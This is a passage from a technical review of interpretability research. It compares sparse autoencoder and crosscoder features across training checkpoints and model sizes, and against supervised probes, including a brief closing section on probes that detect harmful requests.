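| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents generally shifted from single words and word endings towards grammatical categories, and this continued after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, some early latents were specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. A latent for relative pronouns ("that", "que") persisted across all three checkpoints with nearly equal shares. By the end of training, the ten most important latents for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more than before. Hindi shared few of its latents with the other languages, and most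 of the shared ones responded to punctuation.

The researchers checked the relative indirect effect by switching off the ten most important latents one at a time and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage correlated with the relative indirect effect at about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for a measure based on decoder lengths. Decoder length is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to a latent's importance for a task. The higher correlation mainly confirms that the gradients estimate the effect of switching a latent off, as intended.

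In the table, the latent for regular plural nouns had nearly all of its effect at 4 billion tokens and almost none at 286 billion. The finished model still got agreement right, so other latents probably represent regular plurals at the final checkpoint, where one of the important latents responds to plural nouns in technical writing. The latent's loss of effect therefore doesn't show that the model lost the feature.

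The crosscoder was also least accurate on the last checkpoint. Replacing Pythia's hidden states with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Some features of the finished model may therefore have no latent in the crosscoder.

### Old features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. They studied Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, but the same arithmetic applies to two checkpoints.

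One problem is called complete shrinkage. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty lowers each contribution by $\lambda/2$, and any contribution smaller than that becomes zero. With $\lambda = 2$, a contribution of 6 at the late checkpoint shrinks to 5, while a contribution of 0.8 at the early checkpoint shrinks to 0. The latent then has zero length at the early checkpoint, so the feature appears to be new at the late one.

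The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A latent with activation 3 and length 1 at both checkpoints has a penalty of $3\lambda + 3\lambda = 6\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with length 1 at the early checkpoint and 0 at the late one, and another with length 0 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one, for the same total penalty of $6\lambda$. The researcher would then see one feature disappear and a different one emerge, although nothing had changed. Minder and his co-authors found pairs like this in their crosscoder, where each model had its own latent but the two directions were identical.

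Their test for both problems, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. They multiply the latent's chat direction by its activation and find the factor $\beta$ that best fits the base model's hidden states:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert \beta\, z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 means both models have it equally. They then repeat the fit on the crosscoder's base reconstruction and on its error to separate the two problems. Features lost to shrinkage remain in the error, and decoupled ones appear in the reconstruction.

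The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked chat-only by their lengths, but most of them showed signs of shrinkage, decoupling or both. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty to push weak contributions to zero. BatchTopK also limits how many latents can be active, which discourages splitting a shared feature across two latents. This crosscoder labelled fewer latents as chat-only, but more of them passed the test, and the signs of shrinkage and decoupling almost disappeared.

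These results cast some doubt on the agreement study, which used the L1 penalty. The study used the same dictionary size, learning rate, penalty strength and initial decoder length as *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and Minder and his co-authors found similar artefacts in crosscoders from that replication.

Shrinkage can distort measured effects as well as lengths. Switching off latent $i$ changes the reconstruction at checkpoint $t$ by $z_i d_i^{(t)}$. If shrinkage has reduced $d_i^{(t)}$ to zero, the indirect effect is also zero, even if the model represents the feature at that checkpoint. The preposition latent's share of 0.99 at the final checkpoint might therefore reflect a feature that developed late or an artefact of the penalty.

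Latents that belong to a single model also tend to be hard to interpret. In an early research note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that such latents are active unusually often and respond to several unrelated things. In the comparison of BLOOM checkpoints based on English and French sentences, six important latents were specific to the last checkpoint, and the annotators could find no meaning for five of them.

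Ge's team used a different penalty, which levels off for large contributions and so does not shrink them much. For small contributions it rises as steeply as an L1 penalty, so a faint early version of a feature can still disappear. It also penalizes each checkpoint separately, so the total is no higher when two latents represent a feature at different checkpoints than when one latent represents it throughout. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages this split.

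They did find three latents in their largest crosscoder that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each existing only during its own part of training. Larger dictionaries had more latents of this kind, which would be expected if only limited space prevented them from forming. Ge and his co-authors consider such cases rare and largely confined to latents that are active very often. They suggest the model refined the feature over time, so that slightly different texts activated each latent. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, the model did not begin to represent repetition at the step where one of these latents appears.

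BatchTopK is the obvious remedy to try on pretraining checkpoints. Latent scaling is less suitable for early checkpoints because it tests the early model for the late model's direction. Directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, so the ratio could be close to zero even for a feature that existed all along. The classifiers that Ge's team trained at each checkpoint avoid this problem because each can learn its own direction. A researcher who sees a latent for capitals emerge at step 5,000 could train such a classifier at step 2,000. If it detects the latent's activity better than a classifier trained on the untrained model, the feature formed earlier than its length suggests.

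### Would a second run find the same latents?

A crosscoder is equivalent to an SAE trained on the checkpoints' hidden states joined end to end. Ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds learn some different features, and nothing in the crosscoder's design prevents this.

The published tests mostly concern overall patterns. Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder with three seeds, but they reported only averages of measures such as reconstruction loss and the number of dead latents, and did not match latents between runs. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two other Pythia-160M models, trained from different starting weights, and on a GPT-2 model. They also trained a crosscoder on a different collection of texts. Emergent latents began to form around step 1,000 each time. This is good evidence for the timing of the phases, but it does not show whether two crosscoders for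 the same model would share a latent for capitals.

He et al. fitted 21 crosscoders to the readout weights of Pythia models. Twenty placed the readout's reorganisation in the same early training window, and the other placed it in the adjacent window. The shares of latents that faded, persisted or emerged late were less robust, varying with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

Testing individual latents would be simple but would take a lot of compute. A researcher could train two crosscoders on the same checkpoints with different seeds, join each latent's decoder directions into one long vector, and match the vectors by cosine similarity. The researcher would also need to compare the lengths of the matched latents' directions at each checkpoint, because the checkpoints with the longest directions dominate the similarity. Two latents for capitals could match closely even if one appears at step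 2,000 and the other at step 6,000. The researcher could then say that the model came to represent capitals, but could date the change only to within several thousand steps.

### Adding checkpoints

With a fixed number of latents, the compute needed to train a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, since each one adds an encoder, a decoder and another run of the language model. It grows faster if the researcher enlarges the dictionary to fit latents that matter at only a few checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, a crosscoder for eight checkpoints would take about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the same as eight separate SAEs.

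Memory is the bigger obstacle. Each checkpoint adds 1.07 billion weights, and training normally requires about 16 bytes for each (the weight, its gradient and two running averages). One SAE therefore needs 17 gigabytes, a crosscoder with eight checkpoints needs 137, and one with 32 needs about 550. Separate SAEs can be trained one after another on a single GPU, but a crosscoder has to keep all its encoders and decoders in memory at once. Ge's team divided the checkpoints among several processors, which only had to exchange and add up the encoders' outputs. Storing the hidden states for their Pythia-6.9B crosscoder would take around 210 terabytes at 16 bits per number.

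A shared dictionary is much more practical when it covers only a few checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and about 12 hours for three.

Adding a checkpoint to a finished crosscoder changes the sum in the encoder, and therefore every activation. To avoid this, a researcher can keep the old activations and fit only a new decoder, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The new decoder shows how strongly the new checkpoint uses each existing latent, but this method can't produce a latent for a feature that occurs only in that checkpoint. Retraining from scratch can produce one, but the researcher must then match the old latents to the new ones. Retraining from the old weights would preserve the numbering, but with the same risk of inherited latents as in a chain of warm-started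 SAEs.

Interpolation may be enough to extend a crosscoder to checkpoints between those it was trained on. He et al. averaged the encoders and decoders of neighbouring checkpoints to reconstruct activations from eight held-out checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The variance explained stayed within about one percentage point of the level at the original checkpoints. All eight held-out checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later, well after the readout's main reorganisation, so the result may not hold early in training.

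The range of checkpoints a crosscoder covers can greatly change the results. In a crosscoder for Pythia-1B's readout that began at step 0, He and colleagues found that 24% of latents were strong early and then faded, compared with only 0.02% in one that began at step 256. The two crosscoders had learned different latents from the same model. When the researchers judged the first crosscoder's latents only from step 256 onwards, 25% still showed this pattern, so cutting off the early steps does not by itself explain the difference.

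Skipping checkpoints throughout training seems to do less harm than leaving out the earliest ones, since Ge and colleagues saw nearly the same overall trends when they used only every second checkpoint. The OLMo checkpoints from the LRE study don't include the start of pretraining, so a crosscoder trained on them might show hardly any fading latents even if many features faded early.

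## Do the same features appear in models of different sizes?

The OLMo study compared two model sizes as well as eight checkpoints. Comparing sizes is harder than comparing checkpoints because hidden states can differ in length between sizes. Gemma-2-2B has hidden states of 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B has hidden states of 3,584, so the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is undefined. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would allow the calculation, but the result would be meaningless because neuron 5 in one model has no special relation to neuron 5 in a separately trained model, even one of the same width.

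To look for shared features in two models of different sizes, researchers match latents by the text that activates them, compare the geometry of whole dictionaries, or learn a map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

The answer also depends on whether "the same features" means that some latents have close counterparts, that the latents have similar geometry, or that both dictionaries contain the same full list. Suppose a small model's SAE has latents for France, capital cities and percent signs, and a larger model's SAE has those three and one for Ouagadougou. Some latents then have close counterparts, and the geometry may be similar too, if the France latent is closer to the capital cities latent than to the percent sign latent in both dictionaries. But the full lists differ, because only the larger model's dictionary has a latent for Ouagadougou.

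### Latents that respond to the same text

To match latents by activity, a researcher runs both models on the same text and records how active each latent is on every token. The Pearson correlation between latent $i$ of one SAE and latent $j$ of the other is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, b_j)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_j)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two lists of activations and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The widths of the hidden states don't enter the formula. The two models normally need the same tokenizer, however, or the lists will not line up.

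Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this measure to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size that has no attention heads. Both models learned from the same collection of text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they then found the most strongly correlated latent anywhere in Mamba. They also ran two controls that most studies of this kind lack:

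| SAEs compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, different SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia model trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 therefore appears even when the language model stays the same. Retraining the language model lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02. Individual neurons showed almost no correspondence between Pythia and Mamba.

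The 0.02 figure may be slightly too small because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each Pythia latent therefore had twice as many candidates in Mamba, and extra candidates can only raise the best correlation. The rule also lets several Pythia latents match the same Mamba latent.

More than 30% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. These were mostly simple latents that respond to single tokens, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex ideas typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that both latents in such a pair respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. A latent for capitals could fall in this range.

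This is good evidence that many latents have counterparts in another model, but the two models were about the same size.

### The geometry of two dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models of different sizes. They first paired latents by correlation and then tested whether the paired latents had similar arrangements in the two dictionaries. They used two measures, neither of which requires vectors of equal length:

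- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each dictionary to its main directions of variation, then looks for weighted sums of those directions that correlate between the dictionaries. A score near 1 means that a linear map can turn the main structure of one dictionary into that of the other.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents within each dictionary, then correlates the two lists by rank. It scores 1 if the closest latents in one dictionary are also the closest in the other, and so on down to the furthest apart.

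SVCCA similarity between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired latents at random. RSA similarity was only 0.195, although random pairs scored almost zero. The two dictionaries share a good deal of structure when a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, but the distances between latents match only weakly.

These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and his co-authors removed latents that mostly responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. They kept a pair only if its latents shared at least one keyword among their five most strongly activating tokens, and they allowed each latent one partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically 20%. The filter uses only the latents' activity, so it doesn't guarantee a high geometric score.

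The Gemma comparison also used a small sample of text, 22,500 tokens. A latent that activates on 0.1% of tokens would do so about 22 times in that sample, and a latent for a rarely mentioned capital might not activate at all.

The similarity of groups of related latents varied with the pair of models compared. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 32 latents for countries had an SVCCA similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.14 after random shuffling. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 country latents had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference was not statistically significant.

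In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B over more layers. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 in the middle layers and was around 0.35 in the early ones, while RSA never exceeded 0.22. When they combined latents for countries with latents for people, SVCCA fell to 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that models are unlikely to group these concepts together, but a score below the random baseline could equally mean that the measure is unreliable for small groups.

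The evidence does not support Son and colleagues' conclusion that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2-billion-parameter model and use them "unchanged" on the larger one. A decoder direction from the smaller model has the wrong number of entries for the larger one, and an SVCCA of 0.73 only suggests that some linear map exists between the selected latents.

Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between SAEs for Pythia-70M and SAEs for a copy with random weights, so the similarity between trained models does not come from the text alone. They also compared SAEs trained from two different seeds on Pythia-70M and found an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between SAEs for the same layer. Those SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the public Pythia SAEs, so this figure can't serve as a baseline for Gemma. Without a seed baseline for Gemma, we can't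 tell how much of the gap between 0.70 and 1 comes from the difference in model size.

### A map between hidden states

Stitching fits a map from one model's hidden states to another's, which makes it possible to move an SAE between them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of models from the same family.

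Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the hidden states of a small and a large model on the same token. The researchers trained two affine maps, one in each direction:

$$x_B \approx P_\uparrow x_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad x_A \approx P_\downarrow x_B + b_\downarrow$$

They added a penalty that encourages the maps to undo each other. To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, one maps the large model's hidden state down, runs the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. All the added steps are affine, so they can be folded into the SAE's own weights:

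$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} P_\downarrow, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$W_{\text{dec}}' = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow$$

The result is an ordinary SAE for the large model, with one latent for each latent of the original. But its decoder directions span at most as many dimensions as the small model's hidden state has, so the reconstruction omits anything the large model represents outside that subspace.

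Without further training, the transferred SAEs fitted the larger models rather badly:

| From | To | Variance unexplained, original SAE | Variance unexplained, transferred SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 42% |

The transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training them on the larger model, they needed up to 50% less compute than SAEs that started from random weights. The advantage shrank as training went on, because the fitted loss curves for the transferred SAEs fell more slowly.

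The saving leaves out the compute needed to train the small model's SAE. With stored hidden states, training took about $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for the Pythia-70M SAE, $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for the Pythia-160M SAE, and $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ for the maps. If stitching halves the compute needed for the larger SAE, training both SAEs takes about 30% less compute than training each from scratch. But for someone who needs only the larger SAE, training the smaller one first takes about 20% more compute than training the larger one from scratch.

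The larger SAE inherits its latents, including dead ones, from the smaller SAE, just as each SAE in a chain of warm-started checkpoints inherits latents from the one before it. The two dictionaries will therefore look alike partly because of how the researcher trained them, which is another reason for caution when comparing sizes.

In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. To tell the two apart, the researchers took sentences such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and had a language model write versions with the same structure but different content. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version, and semantic otherwise. A latent for capitals would be semantic, so its transfer would be hard to predict.

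An experiment on steering shows why a failed transfer is weak evidence that a feature is missing. For each of 20 languages, the researchers found a direction that makes Gemma respond in that language. They then mapped the directions from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B and compared them with directions found in Gemma-2-2B itself:

| Language | Responses in that language, own direction | Responses in that language, transferred direction |
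|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Gemma-2-2B has a usable direction for Hungarian, but the map did not recover it. Languages that were more common in a sample of web text generally transferred better. The researchers trained the maps on the same kind of text, so an error on Hungarian would have added little to the average loss. Rarely mentioned countries and capitals could have the same problem.

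### Ten sizes of Pythia

The same ambiguity affects a more striking result from Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025). In *The Birth of Knowledge*, they followed one set of latents across training time, layers and model size. They trained a small SAE (512 latents, one active at a time) on Pythia-12B's hidden states at the end of each of 26,074 exam questions. They kept the latents with the most reliable labels, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Economic Growth Factors".

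To apply this SAE to nine smaller Pythia models, they rotated each model's hidden states to fit those of Pythia-12B as closely as possible:

$$W_m = \arg\min_W \lVert X_m W - X_{\text{12B}} \rVert$$

Here $X_m$ holds model $m$'s hidden states, one row per question. $W$ must be a rotation into the larger space, so unlike a stitching map, it cannot stretch any direction.

Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the labelled concepts, and the model with 410 million activated about 95%. The paper suggests that a model needs a certain capacity to store the concepts. An equally plausible explanation is that the rotation fits small models badly. One of the paper's two checks compares the angles between questions before and after alignment with those in Pythia-12B. The correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, the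 size at which the concepts appeared. The other check gave high scores at every size.

The SAE's design could make the jump more abrupt. Only one latent can be active on each question, so a concept is detected only if its latent scores higher than all the others. If the rotation is slightly wrong, a few latents could score highest on almost every question, even if the small model represents many of the concepts. The pairs of country latents in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M show that models below the threshold have some recognisable concepts, though countries may be easier to learn than Newton's laws. Training a classifier for each concept directly on the 160-million-parameter model would avoid the rotation.

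The results over time have a similar weakness, because Sawmya and colleagues applied the SAE from the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B to earlier checkpoints, which it may not fit. Under 3% of concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps and over 99% at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its concepts and regained them so quickly. It more likely changed how it represented them for a time, a possibility Sawmya and colleagues also consider.

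Latents from SAEs trained on the first few layers were mostly inactive in the middle of the model and became active again near the output. A feature found at one depth in a small model may therefore be easy to miss at the corresponding depth in a larger one.

### One autoencoder for several models

Training a single SAE on several models removes the need to match features between separate SAEs. The first such methods came from research on images. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of latents on several vision models. In each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model produces the latent activations, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's own hidden states from them.

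Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, required models to share latents more strictly. They added up the encoder outputs for DINO (a vision model) and for the image and text halves of CLIP, and kept the same top latents for all three. They also trained the autoencoder to reconstruct each model's hidden states from the other models' activations. Agreement across models on the concepts behind each latent was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the earlier method. About 84% of latents were active in all three models, and the rest were active in none.

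The last result follows from the design, because the method makes each latent active in either all of the models or none of them. This kind of shared dictionary is convenient for comparing models, but it is poor evidence that they learned the same features independently.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) gave each vision model a private dictionary in addition to the shared one, to allow for differences between the models. The shared dictionary explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. This small gain doesn't show that the models differ little, because the training loss rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing as much as it can by itself, and 40% of the variance remained unexplained.

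The evidence from language models is newer. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. The models have different tokenizers, so they cut the text into stretches that begin and end at the same place for all four. In half of the training steps, one model determined the active latents for all four, which prepared the SAE for use with a single model.

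Used this way, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When each model selected latents on its own, the models largely selected the same ones. Activations correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as with separate SAEs matched afterwards. This is better evidence of shared features than SPARC's, because each model could have selected different latents in the test. But training still rewarded agreement, and the shared SAE left about a sixth more variance unexplained than the separate ones. Some of this extra unexplained variance could come from features that only one model has.

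All four models were about the same size, so the study does not test whether larger models have additional features. Ognev and colleagues can attach a new model to their frozen dictionary by training only its encoder and decoder, so a larger one would be easy to add. But the dictionary would have no latents for anything that only the larger model represents.

Crosscoders can also span models of different sizes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 100 million pairs of hidden states from matching positions in the text. They rescaled the hidden states so that neither model would dominate the reconstruction. Their goal was to find differences in behaviour, not to measure how many features the models share.

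### Is the full list the same?

There is strong evidence that some latents have close counterparts across model sizes, at least in models trained on similar text. The evidence that their geometry is similar is weaker. It comes mainly from the middle layers and a minority of latents, and it depends on whether one uses SVCCA or RSA.

No study here shows that a small and a large model have all the same features. Comparing SAE dictionaries could hardly show this, because even two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn different lists of features. If Gemma-2-9B's dictionary has a latent for Ouagadougou and Gemma-2-2B's does not, the smaller model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it.

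A researcher could test whether a smaller model has a particular feature of a larger one by training a classifier on the smaller model's hidden states to predict when the larger model's latent is active. Ge's team trained the same kind of classifier at each checkpoint. The classifier would again have to beat one trained on an untrained copy of the smaller model. If it fails at every layer despite plenty of examples, the smaller model probably lacks the feature or doesn't represent it linearly.

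### The same relation at every size

LREs avoid the matching problem because researchers can test every model on the same relation and compare scores instead of directions. Using this approach, Merullo and his co-authors reported that a relation needed at least twice as many co-occurrences to become linear in OLMo-1B as in OLMo-7B.

Each model needs its own LRE because $W$ is a square matrix whose width equals the dimension of the hidden state. Researchers must also choose the layer, scale factor and rank again for each model size. When comparing two models, a poor choice for one could look like a difference between them, so the search should be equally thorough for both.

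As with two checkpoints, equal scores don't show that the models represent the relation in the same way. Stitching offers a possible test. A researcher could map a country's hidden state from OLMo-7B down to OLMo-1B, apply the smaller model's LRE, and map the output back up with a second stitch fitted at the output layer:

$$\hat{o}_B = P_\uparrow^{\text{out}}\left(\beta W_A \left(P_\downarrow s_B + b_\downarrow\right) + b_A\right) + b_\uparrow^{\text{out}}$$

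If this gave nearly as many correct capitals as an LRE fitted directly to OLMo-7B, the smaller model's map would also work in the larger one. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the stitch might have lost the information, as it did for Hungarian.

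## Do latents match supervised probes on concepts named in advance?

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a supervised probe usually does at least as well as SAE latents. This kind of probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, such as sentences about capitals and sentences about other cities. None of the studies below compares latents with LREs, which don't train on labels, but they involve a very similar choice between searching a dictionary for a known concept and testing for it directly.

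### Relations between words

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied four relations between words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The relations were synonymy (happy, joyful), antonymy (happy, sad), hypernymy, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), and hyponymy, where it is more specific (dog, beagle). They took 1,000 pairs for each relation from WordNet, a database of English words, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to predict the relation. Guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time.

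| Accuracy at the best layer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Reversing the order of the words turns hyponymy into hypernymy and vice versa. In a further test, this reduced accuracy on Llama from 89% to 65% for the hyponymy pairs but only from 88% to 81% for the hypernymy pairs. The classifier may therefore identify hyponymy partly by recognising typical words, without much information about the direction of the relation.

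They then trained a similar classifier on the latents of public SAEs with 32,768 latents each and ranked the latents by the weight the classifier gave them. For each relation, they kept the top 256 in Llama and the top 296 in the smaller models. Activating these latents on unrelated word pairs made the Llama classifier choose the intended relation 66 to 79 percentage points more often. The increase was at most 25 points in Pythia and 9 in GPT-2. Switching the latents off in Llama changed a correct answer for 62% of antonyms but only 24% of synonyms. Random latents had less than a tenth of the effect.

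The latents carry information about the relations, at least in Llama. But Diera and Scherp used the classifier both to choose the latents and to measure their effects, and did not measure effects on what the model writes. The number of latents needed is more informative. They tried a short list of numbers and picked the smallest that gave 90% of the effect of 327 latents. In the two smaller models, even 256 fell short, so no small group of latents was responsible for most of the effect. Someone looking for a single antonymy latent would probably not find one.

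The classifier also receives both words and only has to identify the relation, whereas an LRE must produce the second word from the first.

### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is closer to the country-to-capital task because it tests edits to facts about cities. As *SAEBench* (2025) describes it, the test of an SAE has three steps:

1. Run the model on text about Paris and text about Tokyo, and encode the hidden states for the two names.
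2. Train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. Decode the altered latents, put the result back into the model and let it continue the text.

A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two. The mask needs labelled examples, so only the dictionary is unsupervised.

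*RAVEL* has these results for six attributes of cities in Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Isolation | Cause | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 |
| Supervised adversarial probe | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| SAE | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 |

The SAE scored higher than the supervised probe, but its overall score of 52.8 is only slightly above the 50 that an edit with no effect would get, from 100 for isolation (leaving other attributes alone) and 0 for cause (changing the target attribute). For the language of a city, the SAE's edits left other attributes alone 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5% of the time. Country was the exception, with a cause score of 70.0 and an isolation score of 40.4.

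That SAE was small and was trained on repeated passes over 100,000 examples. For a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an overall score of 0.71 and a cause score of 0.68, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. The models and details of the test differ, but interventions on the newer SAE's latents can evidently change the target attribute as well as leave others unchanged.

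Supervised methods can do better still. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of finding the part of a hidden state that holds a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the desired edit to learn which directions to swap, did best. SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They assembled the 113 yes-or-no tasks that Chanin later found most reliable. The tasks include whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a headline appeared on the front page.

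Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples. The ordinary probes used Gemma-2-9B's hidden state directly, and they included logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

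They mainly asked whether someone who already has the five ordinary methods gains anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with only the five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. Picking the winner on the test data would have been misleading, because the best of many noisy scores tends to rise as you add more methods, even useless ones.

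With up to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit noise. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, datasets with 5% to 95% positive examples, and data with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes did not help on average in any of these conditions. When examples were scarce or classes were imbalanced, SAE probes were still selected for up to 40 tasks, so a researcher would often have picked one without benefiting from it.

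SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. A single latent used to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A latent for capitals could have the same limitation, and a researcher who tested it only on English prompts would not notice.

An earlier Anthropic study led by Trenton Bricken found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only those at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activations, on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, in which the probes learn which tokens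 to attend to.

In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that they repeatedly found SAEs promising until they looked harder for a good baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the result more convincing.

The comparison also covered eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with classification, so their results don't rule out that SAEs find real features.

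### Detecting harmful requests

In a similar test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, text added to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others quoted a harmful request for an innocent purpose, such as counting its words. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks.

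The team expected SAE probes to do relatively well on these unfamiliar prompts. If harmful intent consists of a few simpler concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe that uses only the latents for those concepts should not depend on accidental patterns in the training data.

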